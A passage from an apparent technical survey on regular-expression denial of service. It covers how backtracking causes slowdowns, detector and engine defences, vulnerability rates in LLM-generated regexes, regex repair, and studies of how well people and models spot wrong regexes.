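aaaa, aaa·a, aa·aa, aa·a·a, a·aaa, a·aa·a, a·a·aa, a·a·a·a

There are n − 1 gaps between n letters, and each gap either separates two runs or doesn't, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to split the letters into runs. The b prevents a match in every case, but the engine may try them all before it gives up. It also tries runs that stop before the last a, which brings the total to 2^n − 1. *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* gives 16 paths for four letters, one more than this formula.

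Slowdown can also be polynomial. In `^a*a*$`, the engine has to divide n a's between two stars. It can give the first star any number of them and the second any number of the rest, which makes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 attempts, or roughly n²/2.

| Number of a's before the b | Attempts for `^(a+)+$` | Attempts for `^a*a*$` |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 66 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 231 |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 496 |
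| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 861 |

Suppose an engine makes 100 million attempts per second. The exponential regex then takes 11 seconds with 30 letters and three hours with 40. The quadratic one takes half a second with 10,000 letters and 50 seconds with 100,000. An exponential regex is therefore dangerous even in a short form field, but a quadratic one only if the program accepts long input.

The matching convention also affects running time. A simple backtracking engine quickly rejects a string of a's if it tests `a*b` only from the start of the text. If it searches for a match anywhere, it repeats the test from each later letter and reads the remaining a's each time, so the work again grows with the square of the length.

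### A criterion based on ambiguity

For classical regexes, a program can work out from an NFA whether matching may become slow. *Analyzing Matching Time Behavior of Backtracking Regular Expression Matchers* (Weideman, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2016) uses the NFA's degree of ambiguity, which is the largest number of accepting paths that any one string has. For `a+` the degree is 1. For `a*a*`, a string of n a's has n + 1 accepting paths, because the machine can move from the first star to the second at any point. The number of paths has no upper limit as n grows, so the degree is infinite, and what matters is how fast the number grows with the length of the string.

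Accepting paths don't include the failed attempts, which take up most of the time. Weideman and colleagues therefore add an accepting state that the machine can enter from any other state, so that failed attempts count as accepting paths too. The number of accepting paths in this enlarged NFA is an upper limit on the engine's work.

Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues (2017), in *Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions*, prove two theorems that turn this into a test:

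- Backtracking can take exponential time exactly when the NFA has a state with two different loops that read the same string.
- Backtracking can take quadratic time or worse exactly when the NFA has states p and q, and one and the same string can lead from p back to p, from p to q, and from q back to q. The two routes out of p must differ.

In both cases, the machine must also be able to reach the loops from the start and fail after leaving them. `(a+)+` meets the exponential condition because, after any `a`, the next `a` can either continue the current run or begin a new one. Both choices lead back to the same situation, so each additional `a` doubles the number of paths. `a*a*` meets only the quadratic condition, with one star as p and the other as q. Chaining such pairs raises the power, so `a*a*a*` takes cubic time.

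Checking an NFA for ambiguity takes time polynomial in its size, so in the worst case it is much easier than checking equivalence.

The criterion can still flag a regex that never runs slowly, because it ignores the order in which an engine tries alternatives. `.*|(a*)*` has exponential ambiguity, but the engine tries `.*` first, which matches everything, so it never reaches `(a*)*`. Reversing the alternatives gives `(a*)*|.*`, which matches the same strings but can take exponential time. The two regexes would pass an equivalence check against each other, although only the first is safe.

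Weideman and colleagues also give a fuller analysis that takes the order into account, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. They tested both versions on 15,493 regexes from RegExLib and from Snort, an intrusion detection system. The simple analysis found exponential ambiguity in 156 regexes and slower-growing infinite ambiguity in 1,041. It found neither in 9,998, and skipped or ran out of time on the other 4,298. The full analysis confirmed that 122 of the 156 were exponential, found that two were not, and timed out on 32. When the researchers ran the 122 in Java, all but two took exponential time.

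### Whether vulnerability has a right answer

Like equivalence, vulnerability can be determined exactly for a classical regex, given a fixed way of building and searching its NFA, and the check doesn't need a reference regex. But Wüstholz and colleagues note that their analysis is exact only for the automaton, so they also test each regex it flags on Java's engine. Real engines build their automata in different ways, and some avoid part of the backtracking, so a flagged regex may run quickly in practice.

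Backreferences create the opposite problem because a regex that uses them can pass the test and still be slow. Liu, Çakar and colleagues give the example `(a*)\1b`, which takes quadratic time on a string of n a's even though the number of paths grows only linearly. The test relies on each step taking a fixed amount of time, but a backreference has to compare a whole piece of text. If the group has captured k letters, the comparison takes about k steps, and the total for every k up to n/2 is proportional to n². The researchers built a detector for this kind of slowdown and found 45 previously unknown cases in Snort's rules, where 278 of 11,385 regexes use backreferences.

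In *Repairing DoS Vulnerability of Real-World Regexes*, Chida and Terauchi (2022) gave the first formal definition of DoS vulnerability that covers regexes with lookarounds and backreferences. They also found that an earlier definition for classical regexes could classify some vulnerable ones as safe.

Most applied studies use a time or step limit instead. Bhuiyan and colleagues found no agreement on where to set it. In the papers they reviewed, time limits ranged from one to 100 seconds and step limits from 10,000 to 10 billion. The choice hardly affects the result for exponential regexes, since adding a few letters to the input pushes the matching time past any limit, but it can decide the result for quadratic ones. One study they discuss needed inputs of 100,000 to a million characters to cause a ten-second delay, while the web servers nginx and Apache Tomcat limit request headers to about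 8,000 characters. At the speed assumed above, a quadratic regex would take a third of a second on an input that long. Whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on how many such requests the server has to handle.

### What detectors do, and how often they agree

Static detectors examine the regex without running it. The simplest ones look for suspicious shapes, such as one repetition inside another. They are fast but produce many false alarms, because these shapes don't always lead to ambiguity. Others analyse the automaton, which is more accurate but takes longer, and many of them can't handle extended features.

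Dynamic detectors run the regex on many strings and look for slow ones. ReScue, for example, keeps the strings that took the most steps and varies them to produce new ones to test. Finding a slow string is direct evidence of a problem, at least in the engine used for the test, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the regex is safe. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a comparison in which ReScue took about 2,000 times as long as a static tool.

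Hybrid detectors combine the two methods. ReDoSHunter, the one most relevant to generated regexes, first looks for five kinds of risky structure. For each one it finds, it builds a test string and runs the regex on it to check whether the regex is actually slow.

*An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) ran five detectors on 3,506 regexes. Most came from RegExLib, and the rest came from programs with a reported ReDoS vulnerability, in versions from before and after the fix. Of the 1,411 regexes flagged by at least one detector, 1,051 (74 per cent) were flagged by only one, and just five were flagged by all of them.

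The number of warnings also varied widely. These are the results for the 2,853 regexes from RegExLib:

| Detector | Type | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRegex | Static | 608 | 21% |
| ReDoSHunter | Hybrid | 284 to 517 | 10–18% |
| ReScue | Dynamic | 211 | 7% |
| Revealer | Hybrid | 198 | 7% |
| RAT | Static | 74 | 3% |

The figure for ReDoSHunter is a range because the paper counts its findings by type of structure, and one regex can contain several types. ReScue timed out on another 680 regexes, which may or may not be vulnerable.

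Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the tools don't all look for the same structures. But only three of the five tools flagged one regex behind a published vulnerability, even though it had two neighbouring repetitions that could match the same letters, which is a standard warning sign. RAT, whose developer reported a false alarm rate as low as 0.07 per cent, flagged several regexes that no other tool did. Either RAT makes more mistakes than its developer found, or the other four all missed real problems.

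The study can't show which tool was right, because it had no independent answers to check them against. The ambiguity criterion could have provided these for the classical regexes in the sample. Mahassadi and colleagues instead counted a regex as vulnerable if certain pairs of tools agreed, and adjusted this rule by inspecting a sample by hand. The rule marks 440 of the RegExLib regexes, or 15 per cent, as vulnerable. The paper also describes this 15 per cent as the share flagged by at least one tool, but that share must be higher, because SafeRegex alone flagged 21 per cent.

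The regexes from repaired programs provide some evidence that the detectors detect real problems. All five tools reported fewer after the repairs, and the combined rule marked 34 of 330 regexes, down from 61 of 323. (Elsewhere the paper gives 36 instead of 34.) The comparison is rough because both sets contain every regex in the affected code, including those that never caused trouble.

### The engine can remove the problem

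Whether a vulnerable regex runs slowly depends on the engine. One alternative to backtracking, which Ken Thompson published in 1968, reads the text once and keeps track of every state the NFA could be in. On aaaab, it doesn't need to try each of the eight ways of dividing the a's into runs separately, because they all end in the same states. It runs in time linear in the length of the text, but it can't support backreferences.

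Another defence is to keep the backtracking but record each failure. If an engine has failed from a certain state at the fifth letter, it will fail from there again, however it divided the first four letters. It therefore needs to try each combination of state and position only once.

The table summarises the defences that Bhuiyan and colleagues found in the main engine of each language.

| Language | Defence | On by default |
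|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | No backtracking | Yes |
| Ruby | Memory of failed attempts, time limit (2022) | Yes |
| Java | Limited memory of earlier attempts (2016) | Yes |
| PHP, Perl | Limit on the number of steps; Perl also has a memory | Yes |
| C# | Time limit (2012), engine without backtracking (2022) | No |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Engine without backtracking (2020) | No |
| Python | None | – |

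They then sampled 1,000 regexes that other tools had predicted to be slow, half exponential and half polynomial. They ran each regex on the old and new versions of every engine that supported it, with all defences switched on. Far fewer were slow in the new versions. Exponential slowdown disappeared in C# and JavaScript but not in Ruby or Java, and some polynomial slowdown remained in JavaScript and Java.

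A published vulnerability rate therefore applies only to a particular engine, version and configuration. The same generated regex can be a security problem in Python and harmless in Go. Most detectors assume a backtracking engine without defences, so their results are closer to a worst case.

Limits on time or steps prevent long delays but can lead to wrong answers, because an engine that reaches its limit stops before determining whether the text matches. Liu, Çakar and colleagues point out that in an intrusion detection system this can mean that a rule fails to report malicious traffic.

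It is also unclear how often attackers exploit these weaknesses. Wüstholz and colleagues found that 559 of 2,864 regexes in Java web applications could be slow, 37 of them exponentially. They confirmed 41 exploitable vulnerabilities by checking whether an attacker's input could reach these regexes in a harmful form. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a real attack. But Mahassadi and colleagues found 277 of 286 recent ReDoS vulnerabilities (97 per cent) on a list of exploited vulnerabilities that their group had compiled, mostly from security companies' data. None of the ReDoS vulnerabilities they collected appears in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Given this disagreement, the 97 per cent figure may reflect how the group compiled its list more than what attackers do.

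### How often generated regexes are vulnerable

*Understanding ReDoS* applied ReDoSHunter to the 274,320 regexes whose test results the previous section discussed. It reports vulnerable@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated regexes is vulnerable. If the tool flags v of the ten regexes for a task, the usual estimate for that task is

vulnerable@k = 1 − C(10 − v, k) / C(10, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With two flagged regexes out of ten, this gives 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.53 for k = 3. The study averages over all 762 tasks.

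For GPT-3.5-Turbo, vulnerable@1 was about 3 per cent, ranging from 2.3 to 4.0 per cent across temperatures and descriptions. When the model generated ten regexes per task at the highest temperature, the chance that at least one was vulnerable rose to 14 per cent with the refined descriptions and 17 per cent with the original ones. Vulnerable@1 was 2 to 9 per cent for Phi-1.5 and 32 to 39 per cent for T5.

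About 82 per cent of the risky structures that ReDoSHunter found in GPT-3.5's regexes were polynomial. These polynomial cases matter mainly in programs that accept long input.

Passing the tests gave no protection against slow matching. At temperature 0 with the refined descriptions, ReDoSHunter flagged 100 (3.7 per cent) of the 2,730 GPT-3.5 regexes that passed all their tests. The share was 3.9 to 4.6 per cent at the other temperatures. This is unsurprising because the tests check whether a regex accepts the right strings, and a short string rarely shows how the running time grows. The researchers also allowed up to 60 seconds for matching.

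At temperature 0, GPT-3.5's ten answers to each task were effectively identical, so the 100 flagged regexes represent about ten tasks out of 273. With so few cases, the true share of tasks could plausibly be from 2 to 7 per cent. With the original descriptions, only 30 of 1,860 regexes were flagged, which represent about three tasks out of 186.

This is a subtle-bug rate that doesn't depend on which strings the user wanted to match, because hardly any user would want a regex that can stall the program. The problems with the equivalence results on the same regexes don't affect the rate either, because it uses only the tests and the detector.

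The reported rate of vulnerable regexes includes the detector's errors, which matter more when true cases are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's regexes are vulnerable, and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 3 per cent of the safe ones. It will report a rate of about 4 per cent, and about three quarters of its warnings will be false. ReDoSHunter confirms its findings by running the regex, which should keep false alarms down, but nobody has measured its error rate on these regexes. Even a modest error rate could account for much of a reported rate of 3 or 4 per cent.

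### Comparing generated and human-written regexes

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) report a much higher rate in *WildCode Revisited*. They extracted 1,203 regexes from code that ChatGPT wrote in real conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with versions of GPT-3.5. Using four detectors, they judged 354 (29.4 per cent) to be vulnerable. SafeRegex alone flagged 568 and Revealer only 16, so the total depends heavily on how one combines the detectors' results.

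ReDoSHunter flagged 268 of these regexes (22 per cent), compared with about 3 per cent in *Understanding ReDoS*, which used the same detector and similar models. Different tasks probably explain part of the gap. Many RegExLib entries check whether a complete input has a fixed format, while programs also use regexes to search long texts, which often requires patterns like `.*`. Users in the conversations also repeatedly asked for revisions of the same code, so one risky regex may appear several times in the data.

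Khanmohammadi and colleagues think their figure overstates the danger, because a vulnerable regex does no harm if the program uses it only on trusted input, runs it in a safe engine or sets a time limit. The same is true of most figures for human-written regexes.

Those figures vary just as widely. Mahassadi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by James Davis and others, which found that about 1 per cent of more than 400,000 regexes from published software packages were vulnerable. Davis, Servant and Lee (2021) write in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* that up to 10 per cent of regexes can take more than linear time in typical engines. The 2018 study counted a regex as vulnerable only if it caused a ten-second delay, which would exclude many regexes that take polynomial time.

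| Regexes | Number | Vulnerable | How the study decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published packages, 2018 | Over 400,000 | 1% | Delay of ten seconds |
| RegExLib | 2,853 | 15% | Combination of five detectors |
| Java web applications | 2,864 | 20% | Ambiguity of the automaton |
| GPT-3.5, RegExLib tasks | 762 tasks | About 3% | ReDoSHunter |
| ChatGPT, real conversations | 1,203 | 29% | Combination of four detectors |

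Models write vulnerable regexes either much more or much less often than people do, depending on which rows one compares. In the fairest comparison available, which uses the same detector on both, ReDoSHunter flagged at least 10 per cent of the human-written regexes in RegExLib and about 3 per cent of those that GPT-3.5 wrote for tasks from the same library. But the 762 tasks exclude entries with unclear descriptions or failed tests, and those entries may well have had the more complicated regexes. A better test would run the detector on the reference regexes for the 762 tasks.

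All the models in these studies are also old. The sample run of *regexbench* flagged about four times the share of answers on the RegExLib tasks that the GPT-3.5 study did, but we can't tell whether its unnamed model or its detector caused the difference.

### Repairing vulnerable regexes

A classical regex always has an equivalent form without ambiguity. For example, `^(a+)+$` can become `^a+$`. In other cases, a program can build a DFA, which has only one path for each string, and turn it back into a regex, but the result may be too long to read. Researchers therefore look for small changes that remove the slowdown and keep the meaning.

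*Repairing Regex Vulnerabilities via Localization-Guided Instructions* (Sung, Hahn and Han, 2026) describes a method called localized regex repair. A rule-based program finds the part of the regex that causes the problem. A language model then receives the regex, the location of the problem and five worked examples, and writes a replacement. A repair counts as successful if it is a valid regex, overlaps at least partly in meaning with the original, and has no vulnerability that ReDoSHunter finds within a minute.

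They tested this on 1,000 vulnerable regexes from open-source code:

| Method | Repaired | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone (RegexScalpel) | 43.6% | 79% |
| Localized repair with Phi-4 | 59.0% | 84% |
| Localized repair with GPT-5 | 49.2% | 90% |

The result for the rules alone largely reflects how Sung and colleagues chose the regexes. They took 500 that RegexScalpel could make safe and 500 that it could not, so its repair rate could not exceed 50 per cent. Mahassadi and colleagues marked 537 regexes as vulnerable, and RegexScalpel produced a correction that passed their combined rule for 364 of them, or 68 per cent.

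The evidence is also mixed on whether locating the problem helps. Sung and colleagues report that Phi-4 repaired only 32.9 per cent of the regexes with a basic prompt, and conclude that the location is essential. But in a separate test, leaving out only the location reduced Phi-4's repair rate from 59.0 to 57.8 per cent, and with both the location and the examples left out, the rate was still 49.0 per cent. Leaving out the location lowered the rate more for Qwen3-8B, a smaller reasoning model, from 51.0 to 46.6 per cent.

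Many repairs change which strings the regex matches. Sung and colleagues estimate how similar the original and repaired regexes are by generating 100 strings from each and calculating, among the strings that at least one regex accepts, the share that both accept. They chose sampling because exact comparison is hard in general and impossible for some extended regexes. For classical regexes, a program could often check exactly that the repair matches the same strings and removes the ambiguity.

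An example from Sung and colleagues shows why this matters. The original regex finds the headers that git, the version-control program, puts on changed passages in a file, such as `@@ -12,7 +12,8 @@`. It contains `(\d+),?(\d+)?` for a line number and an optional count. Because the comma is optional, the regex can divide a long run of digits between the two groups in many ways, as in `a*a*`. The model replaced this part with `(\d{1,3}(?:,\d{2})?)`, which they present as a sign that it understood the context. The new version requires exactly two digits after the comma, so it rejects the header above, as well as any line number over 999. Writing `(\d+)(?:,(\d*))?` instead would have removed the ambiguity without changing which strings match.

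## Whether people and models notice a wrong regular expression

The repaired git regex rejects the headers it is supposed to find and would go into use unless a reviewer noticed the error. Few studies have measured how often reviewers notice such errors. The best evidence about people comes from Prasad and colleagues, who asked programmers to pick the right regex from four candidates. Studies of models have mostly tested whether a model can tell two regexes apart, which is only part of a reviewer's job.

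### Reading a list of candidates

Prasad and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in research studies, and required them to have programming experience. They assigned 50 participants to each of three groups. Every participant worked on the same four problems:

- **Words** made up only of a's and b's, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position
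- **Times** in 24-hour format, with two digits each for hours and minutes
- **Dates** in the form mm/dd/yyyy, which must be valid dates
- **Variable names** that start with a letter or an underscore and continue with letters, digits or underscores

The control group saw each description with a list of four candidate regexes, as if a model had suggested several answers. They could choose one, say none was right or say they were unsure, but the study gave them no tool for trying the regexes on strings. They answered 22 per cent of the word problems correctly, 62 per cent of the times, 26 per cent of the dates and 50 per cent of the variable names.

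The wrong choices show what people missed. On the word problem, the 50 participants chose as follows (`{2,}` means two or more):

- 19 chose `((a|b)b)+`, which rejects every word with an odd number of letters.
- 11 chose `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, the right answer.
- 7 chose `(a|b)(ab)*a?`.
- 1 chose `(a|b){2,}`, which allows an a anywhere.
- 7 said that none was right, and 5 were unsure.

The two most popular answers, compared earlier by automaton, differ on the string aba. The seven people who chose `(a|b)(ab)*a?` made a much larger mistake. In every string of two or more letters that this regex matches, the second letter is an a, so it matches no word that fits the description. Testing it on ab would have ruled it out. As a group, the participants did slightly worse than random guessing among the four candidates.

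All four candidates for the dates problem were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Thirteen people correctly said that none was right, five were unsure, and 32 chose a wrong regex:

- 19 chose one that allows 31 days in April, June, September and November, and only 30 in the months that really have 31.
- 7 chose one that ends February on the 28th and every other month on the 30th.
- 6 chose one that allows only two digits for the year, so it rejects every date in the requested form.
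- Nobody chose `\d{2}/\d{2}/\d{4}`, which accepts 99/99/9999.

The most popular candidate is the longest. It looks carefully written because it has separate rules for long months, short months and February, but the rules for long and short months are swapped. It accepts 358 of the 366 days of the year, so a developer who tried a few ordinary dates would probably see it pass. Prasad and colleagues suggest that participants found these regexes too tedious to work through and guessed.

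Thirteen people in the control group said they regularly used or wrote regexes, and none of them solved both the word problem and the dates problem. Chance could explain this result. If success on the two problems was independent, only about 6 per cent of the whole group (0.22 × 0.26) would solve both, and a random sample of 13 people would include none of them about 47 per cent of the time (0.943^13).

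The average scores are a better guide to the value of experience. Combining the small subgroups that Prasad and colleagues list gives an average of about 44 per cent correct for regular users of regexes and about 39 per cent for everyone else. (This breakdown includes 12 regular users instead of 13.) Experience therefore seems to have helped little with reading regexes, although a dozen people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

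### How PICK uses distinguishing strings

The other two groups used PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout), a tool that Prasad and colleagues built so that people could judge strings instead of regexes. It works like this:

1. The user describes the regex in words and can add example strings.
2. One or more language models write several candidates, usually about four.
3. A program groups candidates that are equivalent, using the kind of automaton comparison described earlier.
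4. The program finds two strings on which the remaining candidates disagree.
5. The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it as unsure.
6. If the user accepts a string, each candidate that matches it gets an upvote and each candidate that doesn't gets a downvote. If the user rejects a string, each candidate that matches it gets a downvote and the others get nothing.
7. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The program returns to step 4 until one candidate is left with enough upvotes, or none is left.

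The table shows an invented run on the word problem, with each candidate labeled by what it does: `(a|b){2,}` allows any letters, `((a|b)b)+` allows only even lengths, and `(a|b)(ab)*a?` allows only a as the second letter.

| String | User's answer | Any letters | Right regex | Even lengths | Second letter a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aba | Accept | Up | Up | Down | Down |
| aa | Reject | Down | – | – | Down, out |
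| bbb | Accept | Up | Up | Down, out | |
| baa | Reject | Down, out | – | | |

After four simple judgements, only the right regex is left. The user never had to read a regex or think to check odd-length words. A rejection doesn't give upvotes, so a candidate can't win just because the user has rejected everything else.

If no candidate is left, the models may not have produced a correct regular expression, or the user may have made mistakes or been unclear about what they wanted. The user can then reword the description, and PICK applies the user's earlier answers to the new candidates. Prasad and colleagues at first eliminated a candidate after one downvote, but many participants in pilot rounds eliminated every candidate, so they raised the threshold to two downvotes.

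Some distinguishing strings are easier to judge than others. Prasad and colleagues give the example of 10-10-2012, which may separate two date regexes, but the user can't tell from it whether the day or the month comes first. The string 22-04-2012 makes the order obvious. The finished tool therefore also prompts the language model to suggest strings.

PICK can miss an error that all the candidates share. If every candidate for a date regex accepted 30 February, nothing would prompt PICK to show that string. A testbed with a reference regex can catch the error by comparing each candidate with the reference, but a developer has no reference.

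### How much PICK helped

Only one of the two PICK groups could see the candidate regexes while judging strings. Participants succeeded if they ended up with the right regex or, on the dates problem, if they eliminated all four candidates.

| Problem | Control group | PICK, regexes shown | PICK, regexes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
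| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Average | 40% | 64% | 70% |

On the words and the dates, both PICK groups did significantly better than the control group (p < 0.001). The evidence for times is weaker. Prasad and colleagues write that the groups did not differ significantly on this problem, but they mark the result with hidden regexes as significant in their table (p = 0.024). The table contains 12 comparisons, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

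PICK made no significant difference on variable names. With 50 people per group, the observed gain of eight percentage points is compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 27.

One of the wrong candidates may explain why this problem stayed hard. The regex `([A-Za-z]|_+[0-9A-Za-z])\w*` differs from the right one only on names that consist entirely of underscores, such as `_` and `__`. The description allows these names, but they look odd, so a participant might wrongly reject them. Rejecting two of these distinguishing strings would have eliminated the right regex.

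Showing people the regexes made no significant difference on any problem, but 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group said that seeing them was or would have been useful. Among regular users of regexes, six of the ten who saw them said they would have chosen confidently on every problem without testing the regexes on example words, compared with two of the 14 who didn't see them.

The comparison probably overstates PICK's advantage over normal practice. A developer who receives four regexes can run each of them on a few strings, but the control group could only read them. The study doesn't compare how long the groups took, because Prasad and colleagues couldn't tell when participants had stopped to do something else. A candidate needed at least four upvotes to win, so PICK users had to accept at least four strings to select a regex. Some of the improvement may come from PICK users spending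 more time on each problem.

### From choosing to detecting

Participants in the study chose among four regexes, and on three of the problems they could succeed by picking the best one, without being able to say what was wrong with the others. Most of these results therefore don't measure how often people would detect an error when given a single regex to accept or reject, as developers usually are.

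The dates problem comes closest to measuring detection, because the only correct response was to reject every candidate. In the control group, 26 per cent did so. But some people reject every candidate even when one is right, as seven of the 50 participants (14 per cent) did on the word problem. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that people who only read the regexes could tell when the right one was missing.

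PICK raised the detection rate on the dates problem to 66 or 70 per cent, but some of these detections may have been accidental. People who judge strings inconsistently tend to eliminate every candidate, which counts as success on the dates problem. The accuracy figures for the other problems put an upper limit on how often this happened there. When PICK hid the regexes, 84 per cent of participants found the right time regex, so at most 16 per cent can have eliminated all the candidates. The limit is 28 per cent for words and 42 per cent for variable names. All three limits are well below 66 per cent, so PICK users must have been responding at least partly to the lack of a right answer on the dates problem.

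These rates may also differ for other people and other regexes. Nine of the 50 people in the control group reported never having used regexes, and paid participants have less reason to be careful than developers whose own program depends on the answer. Prasad and colleagues couldn't rule out that some participants asked a language model for help. Only the candidates for times and dates came from a model. The researchers wrote the candidates for words and variable names themselves to represent common mistakes, and a current model's real errors could be easier or harder to notice.

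The study's four problems are also a small sample. The control group's accuracy ranged from 22 to 62 per cent across them, so another four could give a very different average. Measuring the detection rate reliably would require many more regexes, drawn at random from a model's output, with each participant judging one at a time.

### Awareness of slow regexes

Distinguishing strings can't reveal that a regex is vulnerable to ReDoS. The slow regex `^(a+)+$` and the fast one `^a+$` match the same strings, so PICK would put them in the same group. The user could then compare them and choose one, but would have to recognise the danger without help.

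Security specialists know about the problem. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted about 400 ReDoS vulnerabilities published since 2014 in software written in six major programming languages. From 2014 to 2023, ReDoS was on average more common than four of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks, but far less common than the top five.

People who ask a model for code seem to mention ReDoS very rarely. Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined 34,478 English conversations in which ChatGPT wrote code. Only two mentioned ReDoS, and neither was about writing safe code. In one, a user pasted a security warning about a software package and asked how to respond. The other included ReDoS in a list of 100 types of vulnerability for bug bounty hunters.

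This is only indirect evidence of what the users knew. Someone who understands ReDoS may not mention it when asking for a short script that will never process a stranger's input, and most of the conversations probably had nothing to do with regexes. But the study's detectors flagged 354 regexes in its full collection of conversations, about 42 per cent of which are in English. The English conversations therefore probably contain well over a hundred of the flagged regexes, and a question about ReDoS might have been useful in those cases.

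A more direct test would show people a regex and ask whether it could run slowly. The anti-pattern study mentioned earlier came close, but its 20 participants judged regexes they had written themselves. People may recognise risky structures more easily in their own regexes than in a model's, or they may be less willing to look for them in their own work.

### Models that compare two regexes

A model overseeing generated regexes can judge whether each one is equivalent to a reference regex, if it has one. With only a description, it must first work out what the user wants. The studies below test the ability to judge equivalence, or an even narrower one, and none measures how often a leading model of late 2026 rejects a wrong regex when it has only the description.

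*RegexPSPACE* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2025), a benchmark by the same group that asked models to shorten regexes, contains the largest of these tests. It has 1,685 regexes over the letters a to d, each with at most 15 letters and operators. The researchers paired each regex with one equivalent and one non-equivalent regex, giving 3,370 pairs. The model had to answer True or False, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

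Small open-weight models gave very different results. The best was gpt-oss-20B, a smaller version of the 120B model used in the earlier tests. With a low effort setting and five worked examples, it judged 88 per cent of the pairs correctly.

Accuracy mixes two kinds of mistake that matter differently to a reviewer, and the published scores make it possible to separate them. Jin and colleagues also report an F1 score, a measure of how well the model recognises equivalent pairs. If TP is the number of equivalent pairs that the model correctly calls equivalent, then

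F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + number of wrong answers).

The best model gave 2,965 right answers, 404 wrong ones and one that the program couldn't read. Its F1 score of 0.8675 implies that it recognised about 1,322 of the 1,685 equivalent pairs and about 1,643 of the 1,685 non-equivalent pairs. As an overseer, it would detect about 97 per cent of wrong regular expressions, but it would also reject about 22 per cent of correct ones.

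The table applies the same calculation to three other models that answered nearly every question. All of them had five worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Different pairs detected | Equivalent pairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 88% | 97% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69% | 79% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66% | 40% | 8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 57% | 94% | 79% |

Phi-4 detects 94 per cent of the differences, but mainly because it labels almost everything as different. The two Qwen models have similar accuracy, so reporting only accuracy would hide that they err in opposite directions. The larger one rejects too much, and the smaller one, which its developers specialised for code, accepts too much.

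False alarms matter more as the model that writes the regexes improves. Suppose that 10 of 100 generated regexes are wrong and gpt-oss-20B reviews them with the rates in the table. It would reject nearly all of the wrong ones, but also about 20 of the 90 right ones. About two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, and a developer might soon start to ignore them.

The detection rates are probably too high for subtle errors. Jin and colleagues built the non-equivalent pairs by matching each regex with another from the benchmark that uses the same letters. Two unrelated regexes usually differ on many short strings, so one well-chosen string can tell them apart. A model's own errors can be much smaller. For example, when GPT-4o shortened a regex in the earlier benchmark, the result differed from the original only on the string b.

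Limits on answer length also affected the results. Reasoning models could use 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) to think before answering. With a high effort setting, gpt-oss-20B produced no usable answer for about 35 per cent of the pairs, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. This reduced its accuracy to 63 per cent, although it was right on about 97 per cent of the pairs it answered. That suggests a larger limit would have helped, but the unanswered pairs may also have been the hardest.

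The limit was even lower for models that the researchers did not class as reasoning models. Qwen3 30B was limited to 1,024 tokens and gave no usable answer for about 93 per cent of the pairs. The researchers also compressed the models' weights to save memory. The figures therefore describe small models under tight constraints, and larger models with higher token limits would probably do much better.

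In an undergraduate report, *Performance of Large Language Models on the Universality Problem of Regular Expressions*, Mussawar (2025) found that four models were almost perfect on a narrower task. They had to decide whether a regex matches every string of 0s and 1s, which is the same as deciding whether it is equivalent to `(0|1)*`. The test set had about 2,000 regexes, half of them universal. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and DeepSeek made no mistakes. Gemini was wrong only on a few universal regexes, and its lowest score was 97 per cent.

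These scores are weak evidence of how well models would review ordinary regexes, because many of the cases were easy. Mussawar built the universal regexes from templates that start with `(0|1)*`, such as by adding another option to it, so a model could often succeed by spotting that piece. The other half of the regexes came from a random generator, which at its lowest complexity level can produce only a single 0 or 1. A program labelled these random regexes using an approximate test, so some labels could be wrong. The report also names the models inconsistently. ChatGPT-4o appears elsewhere as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini is 2.5 Pro in one place and 2.0 in another, and Claude 3 Sonnet also appears as version 3.7.

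Mussawar also tried a few harder cases, using regexes that match every string of up to 36 characters but miss some longer ones. Testing on short strings could never expose these errors. With suitable prompts, the models correctly classified these regexes as not universal. The report doesn't give the number of such cases.

One of the report's sample prompts shows that people misread regexes too. It correctly presents `(0|1)*0(0|1)*` as not universal, but gives the wrong reason, that no string ending in 1 can match. The regex does match 01. It excludes strings that contain no 0, as the report explains elsewhere. Studies that count only verdicts, a practice Recchia and colleagues criticize, would miss this kind of mistake. A reviewer who made the same mistake might offer 01 as a distinguishing string, and running the regex on it would expose the error.

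When a reviewer has both regexes, a program can compare them exactly, so there is little practical need for a model's opinion. A model that can run code could run that program itself. Comparisons like these are useful for studying how well a model reasons about regexes, but in practice review usually starts from a description. A model that misunderstands the description can approve a wrong regex even if it reasons correctly about automata.

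### Models that look for slow regexes

The evidence on whether models notice ReDoS consists of old failures and one recent success. Khanmohammadi and colleagues recall that in a 2023 test by some of the same researchers, ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, failed to recognise a ReDoS vulnerability even when asked about the topic. They describe it as one of only a handful of flaws that the model missed despite such prompting.

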